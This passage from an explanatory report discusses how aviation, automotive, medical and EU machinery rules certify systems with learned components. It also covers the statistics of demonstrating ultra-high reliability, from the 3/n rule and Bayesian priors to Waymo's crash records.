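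The team also has to keep the test data independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 1,200 in a two-minute landing approach. If the team splits them at random between training and testing, almost every test picture will have a near-copy in the training set, and a network that has memorised the approach will score very well. Splitting the pictures by airport avoids this.

After training, the team verifies the learning process and the model's performance on unseen data. It then converts the model into software for the aircraft's computer and checks that the converted version has the same properties. Conversion can change the result even in the small pedestrian network from the earlier example. Suppose its weight for light figures is 0.44. A coat 0.7 brighter than its background then scores 0.308, just above the threshold of 0.3. If the computer rounds the weight to 0.4, the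 score falls to 0.28 and the network misses the person.

The choice of computer also makes certification harder. According to Flaherty, neural networks for aircraft currently need two to five trillion operations per second for each camera, which requires a powerful chip such as a graphics processor. Chip makers keep much of the documentation needed for certification secret. One graphics processor contains 650 KB of built-in code that controls its power management, among other things, and an aircraft company can't predict the effects of that code without the chip maker's help. Two chips sold as the same product may differ in timing because the maker has switched off different defective regions. The current advice is to use chips whose circuits engineers can configure and document themselves.

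None of EASA's new rules are binding yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The June concept paper goes beyond the first proposal to cover more advanced automation and reinforcement learning.

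Industry engineers, working through SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE, have been writing a more detailed standard to go with such rules, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. The draft concentrates on models that finish learning from labelled data before they enter service. It places a development cycle for the learned component between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware. This lets one team train a model and give an exact description of it to programmers who work under DO-178C. An aviation authority would still have to recognise the finished standard before applicants could rely on it.

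For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 treats the dataset almost as a product, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. Analysts look for ways the data could fall short and trace how each shortcoming would affect safety. If the training images include no wheelchairs, for example, the detector may miss people who use them. The team would require a certain number of such images, check that the labels are right and test the detector on other images of wheelchair users. Maintenance matters because streets change, so a dataset from before electric scooters became common would now be incomplete. ISO issued the document as a publicly available specification, a provisional form that it must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

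Under all three approaches, much of the new evidence is still process evidence: data requirements, labelling instructions, training logs and reviews. It is more useful than another code review because it covers the stage where a learned component gets its behaviour. The product evidence consists of results on independent data, robustness tests and a comparison of the trained model with its converted version. The manufacturer must also work out what miss rate it can accept. Aviation at least has established limits on how often a dangerous failure may occur, but these are set per flight hour. An engineer must convert them into an error rate per image, and images from the same landing approach are far from independent.

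### An argument in place of a checklist

A checklist works best when the people writing it know which steps make a product safe. They know much less about this for driverless cars, so UL 4600 requires a safety case. The standard guides its users through building one for a fully automated vehicle (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*). It lists topics to cover and common mistakes to avoid, and grades each item from mandatory to recommended. It does not prescribe a test method, a number of test kilometres or a maximum accident rate.

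AMLAS, a method from the University of York, does something similar for a single learned component. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. According to Chance and colleagues, these stages run in parallel with development, and the team returns to earlier ones when later ones reveal a problem. The safety requirements always concern performance (how often the model is right) and robustness (whether it stays right when conditions vary).

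An example with invented figures shows how an assessor could trace a claim to its evidence. The top claim is that a car travelling at up to 40 km/h will stop for anyone on a lit crosswalk. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 14.4 metres to stop. The team adds a margin and requires the detector to report a person by the time the car is 20 metres away.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
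|---|---|---|
| Scope | A detection at 20 metres leaves enough room to stop | Brake tests and the calculation above |
| Requirements | The detector misses a person in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches, whatever the person wears | Hazard analysis and the reasons for the limit |
| Data | The images cover the relevant people, clothes and lighting | Counts for each combination; a second check of the labels |
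| Training | The team chose a suitable model and trained it properly | Training log and comparison with other models |
| Verification | The detector meets the requirement on new streets | Results from 5,000 test approaches |
| Deployment | It performs equally well on the car's computer | Repeated tests in the car |

Suppose the detector misses four people in the 5,000 approaches, or 0.08%, which is within the limit of 0.1%. The assessor then learns that all four wore dark clothes. Only 400 of the approaches involved people in dark clothes, so the miss rate for them is 1%, ten times the limit. The requirement covered any clothing, so the claim fails.

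The assessor should also check whether the team counted single images or whole approaches to a person. A coat that is hard to see in one image will probably be hard to see in the next, so misses in consecutive images are probably not independent. If the detector misses a person in 7% of single images, treating the misses as independent gives a chance of only about 1.7 in a million that it misses five images in a row, which is probably too low. Counting whole approaches avoids this error because it doesn't require assuming independence between images.

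In this example, the brake tests and the test approaches are product evidence, while the label checks and training log are process evidence. The argument shows which claim each item supports, which a folder of compliance records may not make clear. The manufacturer chooses the limit of 1 in 1,000. Another company could choose 1 in 100 and write an equally well-organized argument, and the assessor would have to judge whether its reasons were good enough. This freedom suits new technology, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor and makes two companies' safety cases hard to compare.

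### Changes approved in advance

A company can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA together with a device that contains a learned component. After the FDA reviews both, the company may make the planned changes without a new application. This avoids a slow, full review each time the approved component is retrained.

The plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes specifically enough for someone to verify them. The second is the company's protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, evaluating it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes may affect each other.

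For example, an insulin pump might use a network to forecast the patient's glucose level half an hour ahead. The plan might allow retraining on new patient data, provided the forecast error falls and the pump misses no more cases of low glucose than before.

| Change | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| Planned retraining, and the new version passes every test | Release it and keep the records |
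| Planned retraining, but the new version misses more cases of low glucose | It may not release that version under the plan |
| A new glucose sensor that the plan does not mention | Apply the ordinary rules, which may require a new application |
| Use for a group of patients outside the approved use | Apply for approval |
| A looser test limit in the plan itself | Generally ask the FDA to review the revised plan |

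The protocol is process evidence that the company provides before making the change. The test results for each new version are product evidence, though the FDA doesn't normally review them before release. The company proposes the limits, but the FDA has to accept them, and the company can't quietly relax them after a disappointing result. The limits are therefore more binding than a number that a carmaker chooses for its own safety case.

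Repeated testing can let an inadequate component pass by luck. Suppose a new version is slightly too inaccurate but has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reusing the same test data makes the results less independent, but developers then gradually learn what scores well on that data. A good protocol therefore limits access to the test data and adds fresh data over time.

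The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also separates planned changes from unplanned ones. A manufacturer's risk assessment should cover the software updates it foresees when it sells the machine. An unplanned change, physical or digital, counts as substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs significant new protective measures. Whoever makes a substantial change must assess the machine again. Unlike an American device maker, the manufacturer of an ordinary machine doesn't have to submit its planned updates to an authority.

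### When an EU machine needs an outside assessor

The Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. For some categories they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments.

Part A of the regulation's first annex lists six categories for which this is compulsory. The European Parliament's summary includes two that concern machine learning. One covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with such systems built in, where the maker has not sold the system separately. A network that stops a warehouse robot when a person steps in front of it might qualify, but one that plans the robot's most efficient route normally would not, because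 it performs no safety function.

Part B lists further categories with a milder rule. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026), a manufacturer may declare compliance itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has officially recognised for this purpose. If they don't exist or don't cover every relevant requirement, the manufacturer needs a notified body.

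Under the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), a notified body assesses only the learned system built into a machine. The Machinery Expert Group endorsed this position in November 2025. For a forklift that brakes when its camera detects a person, the assessor would examine the detection system and leave the rest of the truck to the manufacturer. This division saves work, but the safety of the function depends on both the detection system and the truck. If the brakes respond half a second later than the detector's designers assumed, a forklift moving at 12 km/h travels 1.7 metres further before stopping. The regulation requires the manufacturer to assess such interactions.

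The same guidance mentions three assessment routes: type examination, unit verification, and full quality assurance. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's quality system, so a manufacturer can also meet a rule that seems to require independent testing of a learned component largely through process evidence. Manufacturers can already obtain a type-examination certificate, but it lasts at most five years from the date of issue, even if that date is before the regulation applies.

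### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Most learned components stop learning before they are sold. Flaherty reports that the FAA calls such a model "machine-learned" rather than "machine learning", because its weights no longer change and the same input always gives the same output. It is unclear whether such a model still shows self-evolving behaviour under the Machinery Regulation, and the answer may determine whether an outside assessor examines it.

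The certification company Intertek (2025) prefers a broad reading, under which a system trained before sale counts as self-evolving if its designers gave it the capability to adapt its behaviour based on that training. It is unclear which trained systems this test would exclude. A frozen detector reacts differently to different images, as a hand-written program also can. If reacting on the basis of earlier training is enough, every neural network counts, and "self-evolving" adds nothing to "machine learning". Intertek sells assessments, so the broad reading would bring it business, though that doesn't make the reading wrong.

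The wording favours a narrower reading that excludes frozen models, since they do not evolve by themselves. The drafting history also supports this reading. In 2021 the European Commission proposed compulsory assessment for software that ensures safety functions, "including AI systems", but the legislators replaced this with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour. The explanatory recitals likewise mention machines that can learn to perform new actions, and risks from behaviour that is intended to evolve during a machine's life.

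The best argument for including frozen models is the purpose of the rule. A detector with fixed weights lacks a specification and makes untraceable decisions, just like one that keeps learning. Intertek itself estimates that only a small share of AI applications update their models in operation, and the share among safety functions is probably smaller. On the narrow reading, two of the six compulsory categories would therefore cover almost no current products. Legislators may have intended this as a precaution against future machines, but it would leave out most of the learned components that manufacturers sell.

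Updates make the distinction between frozen and evolving systems less clear. A manufacturer could collect pictures from its forklifts, retrain the detector every month and release a new frozen version. No single version would evolve, but a forklift's behaviour in December might differ considerably from its behaviour in January.

The choice of reading affects a person detector sold as a separate safety component differently from one built into a forklift that falls into no other listed category. Part B includes devices designed to detect people, so a separate detector would fall under the milder rule even on the narrow reading.

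| Person detector | Keeps learning after sale | Frozen, narrow reading | Frozen, Intertek's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement | Notified body |
| Built into the forklift | Notified body for the detector | Manufacturer alone | Notified body for the detector |

EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet. For now, a separate detector would therefore probably need a notified body on either reading. The dispute matters most for built-in detectors.

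The regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy to record data on their safety-related decisions, and to keep the data for a year in case a national authority asks for it. A manufacturer that considers its frozen model outside the definition might conclude that it need not keep these records either.

The European Commission is preparing a guide that may answer the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by a seller of compliance software, reports that the Machinery Expert Group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026. The chapter on AI safety functions was left out because the editors had not fully agreed on it. The guide will not be legally binding. The narrow reading seems to fit the regulation's text better, though the broad one seems to suit the risk better. A cautious manufacturer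 of a built-in detector would therefore consult a notified body before January, or be ready to explain why it did not.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. Many AI safety components in products are high-risk under the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed how these requirements apply to machines.

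The AI Act divides product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A laws. For products under Section B laws, only a few articles of the Act apply directly, and legislators write AI requirements into the product's own law. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting.

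| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments to the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, without the new AI requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | The latest date for the AI requirements for machinery; the AI Act's own duties for high-risk AI in Section A products |

For about 18 months, then, machines will fall under the new regulation without the additional AI requirements. EUROGIP points out that the regulation's general safety requirements will apply in full. Once harmonised standards for the AI Act exist, authorities will presume that an AI system meets the machinery requirements if its manufacturer follows those standards.

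Ståhl and Romani (2026), two European trade-union officials, consider this too weak. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, they imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record allows the driver or a safety representative to find out why. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee. This is a fair objection to relying on standards in the meantime, but moving machinery to Section B did not cause the delay. The amendments postponed the same duties to August 2028 for products that stayed in Section A. The move does change who writes the details, and EUROGIP expects its effect to depend on the content of the Commission's future act.

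Ståhl and Romani also warn that any further narrowing of the term "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The amended definition covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. The provider determines the intended purpose, and the European Union's recitals exclude systems intended solely for user assistance or convenience. A forklift maker might market its person detector as a driver aid. The second part of the definition should usually still cover the detector, but the maker could argue that a missed detection only leaves the driver with the danger that existed before. That argument would be weak if drivers had come to rely on the brake, as they probably would.

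The dispute over frozen models may also affect which safety components must meet the AI requirements. The 2024 text of the AI Act makes a safety component high-risk only if the product law requires an independent assessment, and the new machinery requirements will apply only to high-risk systems. Under that condition, if a built-in detector did not need assessment by a notified body because its weights were frozen, it would also be exempt from the AI requirements in 2028.

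Cars and aircraft were in Section B from the start. The maker of an ordinary car therefore needs type approval under vehicle law but does not have to carry out a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The 2026 amendments extended the corresponding duty to more parts of EU aviation law, so it will also apply to the rules that follow from EASA's proposals. Some small road vehicles, such as e-scooters without type approval, fall under the Machinery Regulation instead, except for the risks of taking part in traffic.

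Medical devices remain in Section A, so the maker of an insulin pump with a high-risk learned component will have to comply with the AI Act directly from August 2028. However, if the company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before that date, it may keep selling identical units without complying until it significantly changes the design. The amendments do not settle whether retraining a network counts as a significant change. If it does, a company might put off retraining that would make its pump safer, because the retrained version would need a new assessment.

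## What compliance, testing and operating records can prove

Most of the new rules for learned components still require much process evidence, as the older standards do. One reason is that nobody can run a system for long enough before sale to show statistically that it almost never fails. According to the textbook chapter *The Use of Formal Methods*, this is partly why the standards' software requirements mostly concern the development process, although people ultimately care about the product. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, both from 1993, quantified the problem.

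### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failure-free uses, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a clean run would have been unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance of 5%, the calculation is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

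p ≈ 3/n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. So 3,000 failure-free uses give a 95% upper bound of one failure in 1,000 uses. The rule also works for hours or miles if the failure rate is constant. The 95% means that a system with p above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, not that there is a 95% chance that p is below the bound.

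For modest targets, the rule requires a feasible number of tests. The reactor shutdown system described earlier may fail at most one time in 500, so 1,500 failure-free tests would be enough, provided they resemble real emergencies.

Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems. To demonstrate the rate by testing, a company would need 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

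Butler and Finelli consider a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also examine shortening the tests by supplying inputs faster than they arrive in real use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that normally receives one input a day could meet the same requirement after 1.3 years of testing. A flight-control computer already receives at least ten inputs a second, so this method would not shorten its testing.

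*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software validation at SIL 4, although the standard acknowledges elsewhere that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. For a function that runs continuously, demonstrating even the least demanding SIL 4 failure rate would take 300 million failure-free hours.

Road deaths are also too rare to measure in a test programme. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The 3/n rule gives the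 same mileage, and much smaller ones for less serious events, which happen more often.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These distances are minimums because they assume no deaths during the test. A single death would raise the 3 in the rule to about 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate (Kalra and Paddock).

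### Repairs during testing

A system can improve slowly during a long test, even when developers repair the faults they find. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a military-style command and control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while its total running time rose nearly twelvefold. The estimate was 289 units after 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, and 1,054 units after 130 failures and 74,364 units of running time.

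This happens because the faults that cause frequent failures usually appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

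### Process evidence as a prior belief

All these calculations assume that the tester knows nothing else about the system. Strigini made this point again in a December 2025 message, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, saying that Kalra and Paddock are right if accident-free driving is the only evidence. An assessor normally has a safety file as well. Bayesian statistics can combine the two by treating her belief before the test as a prior probability, which the test results then update.

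Suppose she has read the file for a flight-control computer. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it is good, failing at most once per billion hours, and a 10% chance that it is bad, failing once per 10,000 hours because of a mistake nobody found. The computer then runs for 10,000 hours without a failure, which takes ten copies about six weeks. A good computer would almost certainly do this, and a bad one would do it with probability e⁻¹, or 37%. Bayes' rule gives

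chance that it is bad = (0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.04

The test alone supports an upper bound of only three failures per 10,000 hours. Nearly all the support for the billion-hour figure therefore comes from the assessor's prior belief, as a comparison with a more doubtful assessor shows.

| Failure-free hours | Chance that it is bad, starting from 10% | Chance that it is bad, starting from 50% |
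|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 27% |
| 30,000 | 0.55% | 4.7% |
| 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.7% |

Even a 4% doubt matters when the target is so strict. Averaged over both possibilities, the failure rate is still about one failure per 250,000 hours, roughly 4,000 times the target.

The example also overstates the test's value by assuming that a bad computer fails often. If the hidden mistake caused one failure per million hours, which is still 1,000 times the acceptable rate, 10,000 failure-free hours would lower the assessor's doubt only from 10% to 9.9%.

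### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can seldom justify a detailed opinion about how dangerous an unsafe system would be. In conservative Bayesian inference, she states only the beliefs she can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to driverless cars. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident that a car meets its maker's goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver, and she wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as one.

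The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal, and the other 10% just above the human death rate, because a car slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest to expose. With g for the goal (1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile) and h for the human rate (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), the number of death-free miles n must satisfy

0.9e^(−gn) / (0.9e^(−gn) + 0.1e^(−hn)) = 0.95

which gives n ≈ 69 million, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. If the assessor is only 10% confident that the car meets the goal, she needs 476 million miles. Good evidence from before the road test can therefore save 400 million miles of driving, if it deserves the confidence she places in it.

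After a death, the method also requires more miles than a common textbook prior does. Suppose one person has died and the maker wants to claim, with 95% confidence, at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles. The textbook prior requires 1.15 billion miles in all, while Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.88 billion, even with the assessor's 90% confidence that the car meets the goal. In the least favourable case, a car that meets the goal would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

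These calculations treat each mile as an independent trial, which is doubtful. If a detector misses people in fog, it will probably keep missing them until the fog lifts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to an assessor who doubts that the trials are independent, and finds that failures in a row raise the required mileage further.

Records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that can interrupt a car's planned manoeuvre. In its example, four of the monitor's 50,000 decisions are wrong, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish between these errors, and the paper shows that assessors who try to use such a log cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic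 conclusions. It can also be hard to tell whether a decision was a failure. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

### Retrained versions and new cities

A company that retrains its detector or moves its cars to another city can carry over the old record only if the new risk is no higher. Zhao and colleagues calculate what happens when the assessor isn't sure whether the risk has risen. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim for the new version.

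| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Additional death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, because the assessor had direct reasons to believe that the old version met its goal, whereas she has only the belief that the new one is probably no worse. The least favourable prior allows for an excellent old version and a bad new one. In that case, the old version's record provides no evidence about the new one, however long it is.

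High confidence is harder to justify for a learned component, because retraining can change its output for any image. A conventional monitor that stays the same when the network changes would help, at least for the failures it can detect.

Manufacturers can also start with a smaller claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call this bootstrapping in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. The few copies of a new system in service might run for a total of 100,000 hours in the first year, so the manufacturer needs confidence in only those hours. If the assessor is already 95% confident that the system has no faults, n failure-free hours make it likely that the next 10n will also pass without failure. A failure-free test of 10,000 hours is therefore enough to start, and if nothing fails in the first year, that year's operation supports a larger fleet in the second.

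Early users bear more risk than later ones under bootstrapping. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical as long as the risk is acceptable at every stage. They agree with a critic, Koopman, that bootstrapping is unsound when it relies on test results alone, so it too depends on the prior.

### What could justify 90% confidence

One possible justification is that the company has built such systems before. If a development method has succeeded in all of its n earlier projects, and the assessor starts with no opinion about how often it works, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at

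(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Eight successes in a row therefore justify 90%. Each success must be a system that really does fail at most once per billion hours, and by the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours per system. By Bloomfield and Rushby's figures, all the aircraft of a modern type together make at most about a billion flights averaging 90 minutes, or 1.5 billion hours. Even the complete history of a successful airliner would thus provide at most about half the hours needed for one of the eight systems.

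The new project must also resemble the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether an automatic landing system is similar enough to a system that transmits the pilot's commands electronically, and they know of no way to measure that similarity. For a company's first learned component, there may be no comparable projects. In that case the formula gives 50%, which only reflects the assessor's lack of knowledge.

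Another justification is that engineers understand why the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the basis of conventional assurance. People examine the design closely enough to be confident that it contains few or no faults, and a feasible amount of testing adds to that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot currently understand learned components this way, so they would place most of the trust in simpler monitors, though they acknowledge that such monitors have limits in cars.

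Mathematical proof is becoming an easier way to gain confidence in conventional code, because AI models can now write proofs that a computer checks, as the AI company Anthropic reported in October 2026. Such a proof is valid regardless of the process that produced the code.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem at the time. They worried that proofs might contain mistakes, which automatic checking now largely prevents. Their other objection still applies. A proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, a proof about the braking program's code could not rule out the radar and camera both mistaking a bridge for a lorry.

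Proofs that are easy to produce may therefore change how certifiers assess the conventional parts of a machine. If a manufacturer can prove that the dose limiter in an insulin pump never allows a dose above the doctor's maximum, the certifier has less reason to rely on code reviews and coverage reports for that property.

### Whether compliance lowers failure rates

An assessor might also base the 90% on compliance with a standard, but she would need to know how often compliant systems turn out to be safe, and hardly anyone has measured this. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper that followed a 2014 workshop, found little compelling evidence that standards such as DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 are effective overall. It calls reliance on such standards an unplanned experiment because people build the software, find out only later whether it was safe, and don't systematically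 collect the results.

Graydon and Holloway are not convinced by the usual argument for the standards, which is that aviation uses them and has a very good safety record. Developers who follow a standard may write safe software because they are careful, and several workshop participants thought the best teams would keep doing so without the standards. Companies have also used different editions, and there are anecdotes about lenient assessors, so two certificates may represent quite different amounts of work. Even a standard that worked well for past aircraft might work less well for more autonomous ones.

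Evidence is also lacking for individual techniques. Graydon and Holloway mention that experts disagree about the value of MC/DC testing and that there is little public data on it. The mistaken OR in the braking example doesn't show how often programmers make such mistakes or how often cheaper tests would find them.

Researchers would first have to agree on what it means for a standard to work. A standard might reduce dangerous faults, keep incompetent companies out of the market, or give certifiers a reason to demand changes. One proposal from the workshop was to check whether software developed to higher integrity levels has fewer dangerous faults in service. Another was to plant mistakes in a program and count how many reviewers find. The second experiment can isolate the effect of a technique, but professional engineers rarely have time to volunteer, and a small exercise may not resemble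 a real project.

For mass-produced devices, a study of failures in service looks statistically feasible. If 100,000 controllers run all year, they accumulate 876 million hours. A failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would produce about 88 failures and a rate of 10⁻⁸ about nine, so researchers could easily tell the two rates apart. Getting the data would be harder, because companies fear that competitors or plaintiffs would use it. Researchers would also have to compare similar products, since a SIL 3 function may fail less often than a SIL 1 function only because its designers kept it simpler.

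Even without such studies, compliance can reasonably raise an assessor's confidence, since reviews and tests find mistakes. But nobody has shown that it should raise her confidence to 90% rather than 60%, and the calculations above are very sensitive to that difference.

### What driverless fleets have shown

One kind of learned system, the robotaxi, now has a substantial operating record. By the end of June 2026, the American company Waymo's robotaxis had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

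The most independent recent comparison with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). All three researchers work for IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran the night-time pedestrian tests. Operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the federal government, including many bumps that an ordinary driver would never report to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They then compared Waymo's rate of such crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas and years.

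TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. That amounts to about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

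Waymo's advantage varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was an exception to the overall result. A record from one city therefore may not apply in another. The study also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, and Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo for its mileage data.

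*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. Its human benchmark also came from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. Waymo summarises the results as 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, regardless of fault.

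*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an earlier study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance. This comparison addresses the possible objection that Waymo's cars are newer than the average car.

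Waymo itself publishes the largest dataset, which covers all 271 million miles and uses human crash rates on surface streets for comparison. The company gives the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which readers can use to calculate approximate totals. The figure for all injuries comes from a company statement quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

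| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,025 | About 185 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment | About 435 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

There are too many minor crashes and injuries for chance to explain the difference between Waymo and human drivers, and studies with different authors and methods agree on its direction. Serious-injury crashes are few, but the evidence is still strong. If three occurred, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 7.8, which is 87% below the human figure. The main remaining doubt is about the human benchmark, which Waymo chose. Small changes in which roads or drivers it includes could shift the result, but only very large changes could remove it.

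The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have about a 5% chance of having none, so even a record with no deaths would only just support the claim that Waymo's cars are no worse. The category "serious injury or death" reveals little about deaths, because injuries far outnumber them. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so the right benchmark for city driving may be quite different.

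A certifier also has to decide before such a record exists. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* compares this to certifying airliners. The FAA can see in retrospect that most types have had few accidents, but at certification it has to tell whether a new type will be one of the rare dangerous ones. A certifier cannot use Waymo's record to settle that question for another company's cars, and can use it for Waymo's own next version only as far as that version resembles the earlier ones.

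Large fleets can at least gather new evidence quickly. Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so they could cover the 19 million miles in Zhao and colleagues' 99% case in five or six weeks. A competitor with 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than ten months. Both companies would collect this evidence while the new version shared the road with the public.

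## Attempts to certify systems with learned components

A robotaxi can build a driving record only after someone allows it on the road, so a company with a new learned component has to persuade the certifier with evidence gathered beforehand. Researchers and manufacturers have attempted or rehearsed this for a braking system, aircraft software, an artificial pancreas and driverless port tractors. They have disclosed very different amounts. Anyone can download the braking system's code, images and test reports, but the public evidence about the newest port tractor is mainly news articles.

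### SMIRK, a braking system with an open safety case

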